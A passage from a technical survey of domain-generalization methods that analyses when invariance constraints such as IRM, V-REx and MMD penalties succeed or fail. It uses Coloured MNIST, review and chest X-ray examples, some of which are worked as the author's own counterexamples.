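V-REx fits its row only loosely, because the regression rule in the previous section that predicts the target from its effect satisfies V-REx but violates $Y\perp E\mid\phi$. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) treats IRM and V-REx separately, because IRM constrains the classifier on top of the representation, whereas V-REx constrains the whole predictor by matching risks.

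Which row suits a problem depends on what stays fixed between domains. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, study domains that differ only in how strongly an unrecorded common cause links the label to the spurious factors. They prove that every such problem belongs to one of three families of graphs:

- **The label causes the features.** A damaged retina changes a photograph of the eye, and so does the lighting in the clinic. $P(X_c\mid Y)$ stays fixed, so the causal features satisfy $\phi\perp E\mid Y$.
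- **The features cause the label, and the label shares a cause with the spurious factors.** The helpfulness of product reviews is an example. $P(X_c)$ stays fixed, which corresponds to $\phi\perp E$.
- **The inputs include both causes and effects of the label.** A set of medical tests may measure both what leads to a disease and what results from it. $P(Y\mid X_c)$ stays fixed, which corresponds to $Y\perp E\mid\phi$.

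Even when the constraint is correct, the domain can be a poor substitute for the attribute. In Coloured MNIST, the link between colour and label differs by only 10 percentage points between the two training domains. A representation that contains colour therefore violates $\phi\perp E\mid Y$ by only 0.1, compared with 1 for $\phi\perp A\mid Y$ on the same scale. When $E$ replaces $A$ in the constraint, the weight $\lambda$ above which a shape-only representation has the lower objective rises from about 0.21 to 2.1.

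### No single constraint fits every shift

No constraint appears in every row of the table for the four types. Independence within each class fails for confounded attributes, and unconditional independence fails for causal and selected ones. Kaur and colleagues generalise this in Theorem 3.1, which states that no single independence constraint on the causal features, attributes and label is valid for every type of shift. They conclude that any algorithm with a fixed constraint fails to learn a risk-invariant predictor on at least one data set, even if there is only one attribute. This could explain benchmark results in which each method did well on some shifts and badly on others.

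The theorem assumes that the causal features cause the label. Kaur and colleagues also analyse the graph with that arrow reversed, where $X_c\perp A\mid Y$ holds for all four types. The confounded path becomes $X_c$ ← label ← $C$ → $A$, and conditioning on the label blocks it because the label is the middle of a chain. If the mix of causal features differs between domains, $X_c\perp A\mid Y,E$ also holds for all four types. A developer who knows that the label produces the causal features can therefore use one constraint for all four types.

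Veitch and colleagues drew a similar distinction a year earlier for models whose individual predictions would not change if only the attribute changed. If the label causes the features, such a model satisfies independence within each class. If the features cause the label, it satisfies unconditional independence under confounding and independence within each class under selection, provided that the attribute's link with the label is purely spurious.

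They tested what happens when the penalty does not match the graph. They trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to predict the score that came with an Amazon clothing review. Since reviewers write the text to explain their score, the label causes the features. They then altered the words "the" and "a" to encode an artificial attribute correlated with the score. With the matching penalty, which penalises dependence within each class, reversing this alteration changed as few as 1.4% of the predictions. The best result with the unconditional penalty was 2.8%, and a strong unconditional penalty also reduced accuracy on ordinary test data. When the model instead had to tell whether a review was about clothing, the unconditional penalty made its predictions more sensitive to changes in sentiment.

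Using the correct constraint may not be enough in the confounded case. In the review example, half the badly written reviews are helpful because half are about books. On a website where 90% of the reviews are about books, 90% of the badly written ones would be helpful. No model can learn this new relation between writing quality and the label from the old website alone. Veitch and colleagues exclude this problem by assuming that the causal features and the common cause have separate, additive effects. For example, good writing might earn a review ten extra votes whatever the product.

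### Reweighting before penalising

Makar and colleagues use a different approach for the graph in which the label produces the causal features. They first reweight the data to imitate the unconfounded distribution $P^\circ$, where the attribute is independent of the label. Under $P^\circ$ the causal features are independent of the attribute outright, so the penalty does not need to condition on the label. Each example gets the weight

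$$u(y,a)=\frac{P_s(y)\,P_s(a)}{P_s(y,a)}$$

In the pooled Coloured MNIST training data, images whose colour matches the label get a weight of 0.59 and the others get 3.33. The training objective applies the weights to both the loss and the penalty:

$$\min_{h,\phi}\;\sum_i u_i\,\ell\big(h(\phi(x_i)),y_i\big)\;+\;\alpha\cdot\mathrm{MMD}^2_u\big(\phi\mid A=0,\;\phi\mid A=1\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the subscript $u$ means that the similarities in the MMD are weighted averages.

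Without the weights, the penalty would bias the model. In the pooled Coloured MNIST data, a perfect shape predictor has an unweighted MMD of 0.35, because high digits are more common among the red images. To get a lower MMD, the model has to discard information about shape or use colour to offset it. After reweighting, the share of high digits is 50% in both colours, and the shape predictor has an MMD of zero. Makar and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models, showing that the optimal risk-invariant predictor violates the unweighted constraint on correlated data, so the developer has to trade accuracy against invariance.

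With unlimited data, the weights alone would remove the dependence on the attribute. In a finite sample they make training less stable, because a few rare images count for a great deal, and the penalty compensates by ruling out models that use the attribute. For linear models trained on data from $P^\circ$, Makar and colleagues quantify this with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. A lower value gives a tighter limit on the gap between training risk and true risk. Let $W$ be the maximum length of the weight vector and $\Delta$ the difference between the mean inputs for the two attribute values. Inputs extend at most $B_A$ along $\Delta$ and $B_r$ in the remaining directions. The upper bounds on the complexity without and with the constraint $\mathrm{MMD}\le\tau$ are

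$$\frac{W\sqrt{B_r^2+B_A^2}}{\sqrt n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{W B_r+\tau B_A/\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sqrt n}$$

If $W=1$, $B_r=1$, $B_A=3$ and $\tau=0$, the bound falls from $3.16/\sqrt n$ to $1/\sqrt n$, so a tenth as many examples give the same bound. The gain is largest when the attribute dominates the input, as the background does in most photographs. In the paper's experiments on bird images and chest X-rays, combining the weights with the penalty gave the best results under shift.

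#### The 2τ bound

The previous section mentioned the bound $R_t(f)<R_{P^\circ}(f)+2\tau$, which applies when the MMD under $P^\circ$ is at most $\tau$. The proof uses the group losses $r(a,y)$:

$$R_t(f)-R_{P^\circ}(f)=\sum_y\beta_y\,P(y)\,[r(0,y)-r(1,y)],\qquad \beta_y=P_t(A=0\mid y)-P^\circ(A=0)$$

Each $\beta_y$ lies between −1 and 1, so it is enough to show that $P(y)\,[r(0,y)-r(1,y)]$ is at most $\tau$ in absolute value for both labels. Let $f$ equal the loss on examples with label 1 and zero on all others. Under $P^\circ$, each label is equally common in both attribute groups, so the group means of $f$ differ by exactly $P(1)\,[r(0,1)-r(1,1)]$. The MMD is therefore at least the absolute value of this difference if its function class contains $f$. The same argument works for label 0.

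This argument assumes that the representation determines the label exactly, because the MMD compares functions of the representation alone. It also assumes that the function class contains the loss restricted to each label. With a Gaussian kernel, the class has a limited size, and if the restricted loss is ten times too large to fit, the bound becomes $20\tau$.

The bound can fail when the representation does not determine the label. In the previous section's example, the model misreads faint green digits more often than red ones, whatever the label. If the representation is just the predicted class, then under $P^\circ$ half the predictions are "high" for each colour, so the MMD is zero and the bound would imply no increase in risk. But the error rate rises from 25% to 34% in a domain where 80% of the images are green.

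### Are the constraints necessary?

CACM relies on Theorem 2.1 of Kaur and colleagues, which states that, under cross-entropy loss, a risk-invariant predictor must satisfy every independence constraint that $X_c$ satisfies. The theorem assumes that $X_c$ contains all the direct causes of the label, that $X_c$ and the attributes together produce the input, and that $P(A\mid Y)$ changes between domains while $P(Y\mid X_c)$ does not.

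In their proof, they take a predictor that violates one of the constraints and write it as a product of two factors, one that depends only on $X_c$ and one that must also depend on the attribute. They then construct two distributions that differ in $P(A\mid Y)$ but have the same joint distribution of $X_c$ and $Y$. The logarithm in the cross-entropy turns the product into a sum, and the part that depends only on $X_c$ contributes equally to both risks. They conclude that the risks differ because the relation between the other factor and the label has changed. This does not follow, since two different distributions can have the same average loss.

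The following counterexample is an original calculation, not a published result. Take a version of Coloured MNIST without flipped labels, so that shape determines the label, and suppose half the digits of every kind and colour have thick strokes. On green images ($A=0$), a model gives the true class a probability of 0.6. On red images ($A=1$), it gives the true class 0.9 if the strokes are thick and 0.4 if they are thin. The mean cross-entropy losses are

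$$-\ln 0.6=0.511\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\tfrac12\,(\ln 0.9+\ln 0.4)=-\tfrac12\ln 0.36=0.511$$

They are exactly equal because $0.9\times0.4=0.6^2$, so the risk is 0.511 however often each colour accompanies each label. The model is therefore risk-invariant, although its output depends on colour both within each class and overall, which violates the constraints.

The equality holds only for cross-entropy. The model classifies every green image correctly but misclassifies half the red ones, so its error rate varies with the share of red images. Its mean squared error is 0.16 on green images and 0.185 on red ones.

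This suggests that a form of the theorem is true if the risk must be invariant for every loss function, not just cross-entropy, across the family where $P(X\mid A,Y)$ is fixed and $P(A\mid Y)$ can vary freely. Every function of the output must then have the same average for both attribute values within each class, so the output must be independent of the attribute within each class. Separation is therefore necessary as well as sufficient.

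The theorem also holds for optimal predictors when the best predictor under $P^\circ$ is a risk-invariant function of $X_c$ alone, as in the setting of Makar and colleagues. Cross-entropy under $P^\circ$ has only one minimiser, the true probability of the label given the input. Any optimal risk-invariant predictor must match the risk of this minimiser, and therefore its outputs. These outputs depend only on $X_c$, so they satisfy every independence constraint that $X_c$ does. The model in the counterexample is far from optimal, because a model that identified the shapes correctly could reach zero loss.

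The conclusion that a fixed constraint must fail on some data set needs the same qualification, because its proof uses Theorem 2.1. The constant predictor from the previous section is risk-invariant and satisfies any independence constraint involving the attribute. A fixed constraint can therefore produce a risk-invariant predictor under any type of shift, but it excludes the optimal risk-invariant predictor when the causal features violate the constraint.

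## Why satisfying the constraints is not enough

Even if a developer has recorded every spurious attribute, has unlimited data and has trained a model to a penalty of exactly zero, the model can fall short in three ways. Its risk may change in a new domain. Its risk may be equal in every domain but higher than necessary. Its prediction for a particular person may change when only the attribute changes, which means it lacks counterfactual invariance. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that the constraints they derive are not sufficient, because the data do not identify the causal features.

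### Independence without equal risk

The following example has a confounded attribute. It is an original calculation, not a published result. A shopping website wants to predict which reviews readers will mark as helpful. All variables are 0 or 1, and the XOR of two variables is 1 when they differ.

1. $S=1$ if the review is long, which is true of half of all reviews.
2. $C=1$ if the product is a cheap accessory, which is true of 25% of reviews, whatever their length.
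3. In 80% of cases, readers prefer long reviews of ordinary products and short reviews of accessories, so the label is $Y=S\text{ XOR }C$. In the other 20%, only the product matters and $Y=C$.
4. $A=1$ if the tone is enthusiastic. $A$ equals $C$ for 90% of the training reviews but only 10% of the reviews on a new website.

The text reveals $S$ and $A$ but not $C$. Since $C$ causes both the label and the tone, the constraint for confounded attributes requires the representation to be independent of $A$. Length satisfies this constraint, but so does $S\text{ XOR }A$. Half the reviews of each tone are long, so $S\text{ XOR }A$ equals 1 for half the calm reviews and half the enthusiastic ones.

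| Predictor | Dependence on $A$ | Training error | Error on the new website |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| $S\text{ XOR }A$ | 0 | 18% | 82% |
| Always "not helpful" | 0 | 45% | 45% |

When $Y=S\text{ XOR }C$, the second predictor is right whenever $A=C$. When $Y=C$, it is right half the time. Its accuracy is therefore

$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.5=82\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.5=18\%$$

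No function of length and tone has a lower training error than $S\text{ XOR }A$. Its cross-entropy loss (0.46) is also lower than that of length alone (0.60). Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ makes no difference because both penalties are zero.

Conditioning on the domain doesn't help either, because $S\text{ XOR }A$ is independent of the domain, and of the tone within each domain. It therefore satisfies every constraint that Kaur and colleagues list for confounded attributes. But if tone matched product type 80% of the time on a second training website, its error there would be 26%. Unlike an independence penalty, a penalty on unequal risks could detect this difference in error.

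The example works because product type reverses the effect of length. Suppose instead that the two effects simply add, so that $Y=g(S)+k(C)+\text{noise}$. For any prediction $f$ that is a function of $S$ and $A$ and is independent of $A$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-g(S)-m)^2\big]+\text{constant},\qquad m=\mathbb{E}[k(C)]$$

The best such prediction is $g(S)+m$, which ignores tone. In this case, independence combined with a low squared error does select the causal predictor.

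In general, however, a network that can infer the attribute from the input can make any continuous score independent of the attribute by replacing each score with its rank among examples with the same attribute value. This works because ranks are spread evenly within every group. The network then needs the attribute to satisfy the constraint. Something similar happened in Makar and D'Amour's chest X-ray experiment, where a penalty on overall dependence led the network to use sex in the opposite direction.

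### When independence within each class is enough

An earlier section showed that independence within each class guarantees equal risk if $P(Y)$ and $P(X\mid A,Y)$ stay fixed. But in the review example, $P(X\mid A,Y)$ changes. Among helpful reviews with an enthusiastic tone, 32% are long in training and 96% are long on the new website. Length affects readers the same way in both places, but tone indicates a different kind of product on the new website.

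Enforcing the within-class constraint here would make matters worse, because it penalises length more than $S\text{ XOR }A$. Averaged over the two labels, and measured as in the Coloured MNIST calculation, the penalties are 0.59 and 0.18. A predictor can even satisfy the constraint exactly and still fail. Suppose it marks enthusiastic reviews as helpful only if they are short, and marks calm reviews as helpful with a probability of about 70% if they are long and 18% if they are short. The exact values of these two probabilities can be chosen so that its predictions are independent of tone within each class in the training data. Its error is then 30% in training and 79% on the new website.

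The guarantee also fails for attribute values that are absent from the training data. A penalty computed on red and green digits does not constrain the model's predictions on blue ones. If the model misclassifies 25% of red and green digits but 50% of blue ones, its error rises from 25% to 30% in a domain where a fifth of the digits are blue.

Mechanisms can change too. A hospital may buy a new scanner but record it under the old name, so that the same attribute value affects the image differently, or its patients may become harder to diagnose, which changes $P(X_c\mid Y)$. In both cases, the group losses in the new domain differ from those measured in training.

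### Equal risk that is higher than necessary

A constant predictor satisfies every independence constraint, and training can produce one. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Pairs with a negation word such as "not" in the second sentence are much more likely to be contradictions, so they used negation as the attribute. Because the annotators wrote the sentences to fit a given label, the appropriate constraint is independence within each class.

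A moderate penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst-performing group, where groups are defined by label and attribute, with little loss of overall accuracy. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer for every pair, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero. The model still satisfied the constraint, because a constant answer is independent of negation within each class.

Selecting a trained model by how well it satisfies a constraint creates the same risk. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) kept the model whose measured dependence was lowest on held-out data. The table shows their accuracy on Coloured MNIST with each domain in turn as the test domain.

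| Method and selection rule | Colour agrees 90% | Colour agrees 80% | Colour agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, standard selection | 71.8% | 72.8% | 10.0% |
| TCRI, lowest dependence | 54.7% | 60.1% | 53.0% |
| TCRI, best accuracy on held-out test-domain data | 68.2% | 67.7% | 56.4% |

Salaudeen and Koyejo take the similar accuracies in the second row as evidence that the model uses information that is valid in all three domains. But guessing would also score about 50% in every domain, with even less variation. The third row shows that training produced better models, which the selection rule did not select.

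#### Missing causal features

A representation can also omit some of the causes of the label. Salaudeen and Koyejo give an example with two causes, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The label is 0 if the point $(z_1,z_2)$ lies inside a circle around the origin and 1 if it lies outside. Let the radius be 1, and let $z_2$ be uniform between −1 and 1 in one domain and between 0 and 2 in another. A model that knows only that $z_1=0$ should be certain of label 0 in the first domain, but should give it a probability of 50% in the second. At $z_1=0.6$, the probability of label 0 falls from 80% to 40%. (These values come from the geometry, since the formula printed in the paper is correct only at $z_1=0$, and there it gives the probability of label 0 rather than label 1.)

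No spurious attribute is involved, so a predictor that uses only $z_1$ can pass every independence test and still have unequal risk. If $z_2$ has the same distribution in all the training domains, comparing those domains will not reveal that the predictor omits it either.

Their method, TCRI, tries to keep all the causes together. It learns two representations, $\Phi$ and $\Psi$, with these requirements:

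- Together, $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ contain all the information about the label that the causes and effects of the label provide.
- $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ are independent within each class and domain.
- The best classifier on top of $\Phi$ is the same in every training domain, as in IRM.

The label is a collider between its causes, so fixing the label normally makes them dependent. Placing one cause in $\Phi$ and another in $\Psi$ would then violate the second requirement. After training, the model discards $\Psi$ and predicts from $\Phi$.

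In a simulation where the target had one cause and one effect, TCRI gave the cause a weight of 1.11 and the effect a weight of 0.01, close to the 1.13 and 0 of a regression on the cause alone. IRM gave the cause 0.83 and the effect 0.18.

The argument can fail if the causes are correlated to begin with. Suppose two risk factors each occur in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, and are independent within each group. TCRI can then put one factor in each representation without penalty and discard one factor after training. Salaudeen and Koyejo also acknowledge that their method cannot determine which representation to keep if the effects of the label predict it equally well in every domain.

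Another test of TCRI used a rearranged set of pictures in which artistic style predicted the class in one domain and the opposite class in another. An ordinary network scored 31.2% and 42.8% on these two domains and 97.6% on photographs. One version of TCRI scored 62.8%, 62.3% and 65.0%, respectively. It nearly doubled the worst accuracy but lowered accuracy on photographs by a third.

#### Useful features that the attribute affects

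Sometimes invariance requires the model to discard useful information. Veitch and colleagues imagine enthusiastic customers who write longer, more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. A predictor that is counterfactually invariant to sentiment has to ignore this extra detail, even if detail makes a review more helpful on every website.

There is a proof that the best counterfactually invariant predictor doesn't always have the lowest worst-case risk. It does if the conditions of the transfer theorem (discussed below) hold, the attribute's link with the label is purely spurious, and every attribute value occurs with at least two labels.

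### Individual predictions can still change

Let $X(a)$ be the input that would have occurred if the attribute had been $a$ and everything else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance requires $f(X(a))=f(X(a'))$ for all values $a$ and $a'$ and for almost every individual. Veitch and colleagues prove that the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest training risk is also the best counterfactually invariant predictor in a new domain, provided that only the confounding or selection differs and the label frequencies stay the same. When the features cause the label, the theorem also requires a purely spurious link and, under confounding, additive effects.

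A penalty enforces only the independence that counterfactual invariance implies. Veitch and colleagues give two reasons why this independence is weaker than counterfactual invariance. Independence describes groups, while counterfactual invariance is about individuals, and a prediction can be independent of an attribute that affects it. Suppose one of a hospital's two scanners makes images 10 units brighter, but the hospital uses it for patients whose images would otherwise be 10 units darker. Brightness then has the same distribution for both scanners, although switching scanners would change any given patient's image. This happens because of an omitted common cause, which makes some patients' images darker and also determines which scanner they get. Veitch and colleagues note that attribute values missing from the training data can have a similar effect.

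Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show how large the first gap can be. Take a binary prediction that depends on a binary attribute and on other factors. For each individual, the prediction must follow one of four patterns. It is always 0, always 1, equal to the attribute or the opposite of the attribute. The following three models produce identical data if the attribute is assigned at random:

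| Pattern | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Always 1 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Equal to the attribute | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Opposite of the attribute | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| **Predictions that would change with the attribute** | **0%** | **50%** | **100%** |

In all three, half the predictions are 1 for each attribute value, so the prediction is independent of the attribute. Fawkes and Evans prove that independence alone doesn't limit the share of predictions that would change if the attribute changed, but the frequency of the predictions does. If a share $p$ of the predictions are 0 for both attribute values, their formula implies that at least $|1-2p|$ of the predictions would stay the same. For example, if a model flags 10% of patients in each group, changing the attribute can alter the prediction for at most 20% of them.

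#### Equal risk with changing predictions

Equal risk does not rule out such changes either. Suppose half the digits of every kind and colour have thick strokes. A model gives the true class a probability of 0.9 if the digit is red and thick or green and thin, and 0.6 otherwise. Within each class, the model's outputs then have the same distribution for both colours. The average cross-entropy loss is 0.31 however often each colour appears with each label, but recolouring any digit changes its predicted probabilities.

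Recording stroke thickness as a second attribute would not necessarily help. If red and green are equally common within each class in the training data, the outputs are also independent of thickness, so separate penalties for colour and thickness are both zero. Only a penalty that compares all four combinations of colour and thickness would detect the dependence. A different kind of shift can also raise the risk. If all red digits in a new domain are thin and all green ones thick, every digit gets 0.6 and the loss rises to 0.51.

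*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives a more natural example, using restaurant reviews. Half the positive sentences say that the food "is delicious" and half say that it "isn't disappointing". Half the negative ones say that it "is disappointing" and half say that it "isn't delicious". Negation and the choice of adjective are each independent of the sentiment, but changing either one reverses it. Here the true label, rather than a prediction, depends on a feature without being correlated with it. Eisenstein notes that such a perfect balance would be extremely rare in real language.

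#### How often invariance is possible

Fawkes and Evans go further and argue that counterfactual invariance is unusual even when the independences hold. In their binary example, only one of infinitely many models that fit the data is invariant. They prove that for almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only counterfactually invariant functions are those that use no variable affected by the attribute. If the attribute affects every input, only constant functions remain.

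"Almost all" here means that the exceptions would have probability zero if someone chose the model's parameters at random from a continuous range. The parameters behind real data may not resemble a random choice. Fawkes and Evans give an exception in which the attribute either leaves a number unchanged or adds 2 to it, so it never changes whether the number is odd or even. Similarly, recolouring a digit doesn't change its shape. Their result is a reason not to infer invariance from independence, but it doesn't show that invariant features are rare in images.

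The experimental results are also better than the theory suggests. With the correct penalty, as few as 1.4% of predictions changed in the test with altered words described in the previous section. Networks do not necessarily learn the combinations that defeat a penalty, but a low penalty does not guarantee that they have avoided them, so developers have to check by altering inputs.

### Failures of invariant risk minimisation

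IRM enforces a different constraint, and satisfying it can also leave risks unequal. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* analyses a version of Coloured MNIST that keeps only two bits of each image, the digit class and the colour. The digit class matches the label 90% of the time. Colour matches the label 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains, and 10% of the time in the test domain. The labels are −1 and 1, and the loss is half the squared error.

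| Method | Colour agrees 80% | Colour agrees 75% | Test domain, colour agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, linear version | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| IRM, full version | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The linear version, on which the practical penalty is based, does worse in the test domain than ordinary training does. Its predictor outputs about ±0.96 when shape and colour agree and ±0.29 when they disagree, so it still depends on colour.

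The linear constraint requires only that rescaling the output cannot reduce the loss in any training domain. With squared error, this means

$$\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)^2]=\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)\,Y]$$

Full IRM is much stricter than the linear condition because it requires the average label for each output value to be the same in every domain. Both sides of the linear condition change linearly with how often colour agrees with the label, so a predictor that satisfies it at 80% and 75% agreement also satisfies it at every other percentage, including the test domain's 10%. Adding more domains of this kind would not exclude the predictor, even though its loss ranges from 0.15 to 0.38 across them.

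IRM needs many training domains even in a simple linear setting, and it can fail with nonlinear models. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* describes an example by Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in which a predictor nearly minimises the practical IRM objective and nearly matches IRM in the training domains, but does no better than ordinary training in domains far from the training data. The example relies on domains that barely overlap, so the representation can memorise them, and a penalty computed on the training domains cannot control what the network does elsewhere.

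### Errors in estimating the penalty

So far, the calculations have assumed unlimited data. With a finite sample, even the right predictor appears to violate its constraint. A shape predictor that is correct 75% of the time in both domains might be correct on 72 of 100 images from one and 79 of 100 from the other. A developer who insisted on exact equality in the sample would reject this predictor. For this reason, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* describes IRM as extremely fragile to sampling.

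Within-class penalties need enough examples from every group in each batch. With the batch size and proportions in Makar and D'Amour's experiment, a random batch would contain about two men with pneumonia on average. About one batch in seven would contain none, making the penalty for the pneumonia class impossible to calculate.

Small groups also add noise that counts against valid features. Suppose a feature is present in half of all pneumonia patients, regardless of sex. In a batch with 2 men and 17 women with pneumonia, the expected squared difference between the two sample averages is

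$$\frac{0.25}{2}+\frac{0.25}{17}\approx0.14$$

The true difference is zero, but if the penalty uses this squared difference without correcting for sample size, the model can still reduce the penalty by making the feature closer to constant. Larger batches or a corrected estimate would reduce the problem, but a strong penalty could still remove useful information.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

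The danger of discarding useful information is central to *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* by Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), who ask why specialised methods often fail to beat ordinary training. Their goal is a predictor with the lowest possible risk in every domain, including unseen ones, which is more demanding than risk invariance.

They identify two necessary conditions:

- The predictor is optimal in every training domain.
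- The representation keeps all the information in the input about the causal features, though it may keep other information too.

Meeting the first condition becomes sufficient if one of the following also holds:

- The representation contains only the invariant information.
- The training domains together cover every combination of causal and spurious features.
- The predictor remains optimal on every altered version of the training data that preserves the causal features.

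These results assume unlimited data in each domain, training domains that cover all values of the causal features, and inputs that contain all the information the causal features carry about the label. With only a few training domains, a developer cannot verify the sufficient conditions. Vuong and colleagues argue that existing methods are designed to meet them anyway, and violate the necessary conditions as a result.

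For example, some methods force the representation to have the same distribution in every domain. If half the patients at one hospital are sick and a tenth at another, a model that uses such a representation must diagnose the same share $q$ of patients as sick at both. Its error rates are at least $|0.5-q|$ and $|0.1-q|$, which add up to at least 40 percentage points. A model with a perfectly aligned representation therefore can't be accurate at both hospitals, however much data the developer has.

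Compressing the representation can do similar damage. Vuong and colleagues penalised the amount of information the representation contains. When they raised the penalty's weight from 1 to 100, average accuracy on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, fell from 88.1% to 75.8%. Accuracy on sketches fell from 82.6% to 44.1%.

They propose aligning domains only among examples for which the model makes the same prediction, which removes the conflict with label frequencies. This method averaged 64.6% on five benchmarks, compared with a reported 63.3% for ordinary training, although the five scores they list for ordinary training average 62.5%. On VLCS, a set of photographs from four collections, the method scored 76.4%, while IRM, V-REx and three other methods scored between 77.5% and 78.6%. This contradicts their claim that it beats all the alternatives on every data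 set.

Combining several models had a larger effect. Ordinary training averaged 66.9% with SWAD, which averages a network's weights from different points in training. Vuong and colleagues suggest that different models capture different parts of the causal information, so combining them preserves more of it. The improvement fits this explanation, but they did not measure how much causal information the models retained.

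Their framework also assumes that once the causal features are known, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label. This is not true of Coloured MNIST, where the label determines the colour, so colour carries extra information in every domain. The shape predictor is the optimal risk-invariant predictor, but it fails their first necessary condition because it is not optimal in either training domain. Ordinary training also produces a predictor that relies on colour, even though the training data include every combination of shape and colour. Their necessary conditions therefore do not carry over to risk invariance when the label influences the attribute.

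## How unobserved spurious attributes still affect predictions

Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints cannot remove the influence of unobserved spurious attributes. Their causal graph allows for such attributes, but computing a penalty on dependence requires recorded values of the attribute. Without those values, the model can still detect the attribute in the image and use it to make predictions.

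Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, and half its patients are sick. Each image contains three features that are independent within each class:

- **Scanner type ($A$, recorded):** the hospital used a portable scanner for 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones.
- **Metal marker ($U$, unrecorded):** a marker is visible in 90% of sick patients' images and 10% of healthy patients' images.
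- **Shadow on the lung ($X_c$, the causal feature):** 75% of sick patients and 25% of healthy ones have it.

This example and its variations below are original calculations, not published results. The diagnosis influences the choice of scanner, so the correct constraint is independence from the scanner within each class. A representation that contains only the marker satisfies this constraint exactly, so its penalty is zero however large the weight $\lambda$. Predicting from the marker misclassifies 10% of the training images, compared with 25% for the shadow, so training favours the marker. In a new hospital where the marker matches the diagnosis only 10% of the time, the error rises to 90%.

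The table compares the best predictor for each set of features. A link "reverses" when the share of matches falls from 90% to 10%.

| Predictor | Training error | Scanner link reverses | Marker link reverses | Both reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (all three features) | 5.5% | 29.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| Penalty on the scanner (marker and shadow) | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Shadow only | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

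The penalty works as intended when the scanner link reverses, but it makes the model much worse when the marker link reverses. Without a penalty, the best model takes a majority vote of the three features, so the scanner and the shadow can together outvote a misleading marker. Once the penalty removes the scanner, the model's prediction always follows the marker.

Independence within each class no longer guarantees equal risk here, because a change in the use of markers alters the distribution of images for each combination of scanner and diagnosis. Write $r(a,u,y)$ for the mean loss among images with scanner $a$, marker $u$ and diagnosis $y$. Independence from the scanner makes only the following average equal for both scanners:

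$$\sum_u P_s(u\mid a,y)\;r(a,u,y)$$

The marker-only model has an average error of 10% with either scanner, with 0% error where the marker matches the diagnosis and 100% where it doesn't. If the marker's use can also change, a risk-invariant model must have the same loss for both values of $u$.

### When the recorded and unrecorded attributes are correlated

A penalty on a recorded attribute also affects anything correlated with it. For example, the scanner and the marker could be replaced with two continuous measurements, image contrast ($A$, recorded) and sharpness ($U$, unrecorded). Within each class, both are normally distributed with variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. Both have mean 1.28 for sick patients and −1.28 for healthy ones, so either measurement alone gives a 10% error.

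If $\rho$ is above zero, sharpness violates the constraint. But a network that can measure contrast as well can compute $U-\rho A$, which is independent of $A$ within each class and still predicts the diagnosis. With $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function, its error is

$$\Phi\!\left(-1.28\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}}\right)$$

| Correlation within each class | Training error of $U-\rho A$ | Error if only sharpness reverses |
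|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 38% | over 99.9% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the remainder still predicts the training labels better than the shadow does. But it does worse than sharpness alone when the link between sharpness and the label reverses, because subtracting contrast pushes the score further in the wrong direction. At a correlation of 1, there is no remainder, so the penalty on contrast removes sharpness completely, even though nobody recorded it.

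### When an unrecorded attribute causes the recorded one

In the previous section's scanner example, a hospital used its brighter scanner for exactly the patients whose images would otherwise be 10 units darker, which cancelled the difference. Suppose these patients are the heavily built half of each class, and pneumonia adds 6 units of brightness. Every healthy patient's image then has a brightness of 0 and every sick patient's a brightness of 6, so a model that flags images brighter than 3 makes no errors. Within each class, brightness has the same distribution for both scanners, so the penalty is zero.

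A second hospital has the same machines and the same kinds of patients, but assigns scanners at random. A quarter of its images are 10 units too bright and another quarter are 10 units too dark. The model misclassifies a quarter of the healthy patients and a quarter of the sick ones, so its error rises from 0% to 25%. The scanner is unrelated to the diagnosis in both hospitals, but its relationship to patients' build differs between them, and neither hospital records build.

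The penalty is a poor warning even if the first hospital sometimes breaks its rule. If the hospital follows the rule for 90% of patients, the representation's dependence on the scanner is only 0.1, on a scale where 1 means that the scanner can be identified exactly from the representation. Under random assignment, the dependence is 0.5.

Worse, the unrecorded variable may also influence the causal features. If older patients tend to have larger tumours and usually get the portable scanner, the penalty discourages the model from using tumour size. The developer cannot condition on age because nobody recorded it.

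### Features that are invariant only in the training domains

Data from several hospitals can reveal an unrecorded attribute if its link with the label varies between them. If the marker matches the diagnosis for 90% of patients in one training hospital and 70% in another, a model that uses only the marker misclassifies 10% of images in the first and 30% in the second. Its average error of 20% is still lower than the 25% error of a model that uses only the shadow, so ordinary training produces a model that relies on the marker.

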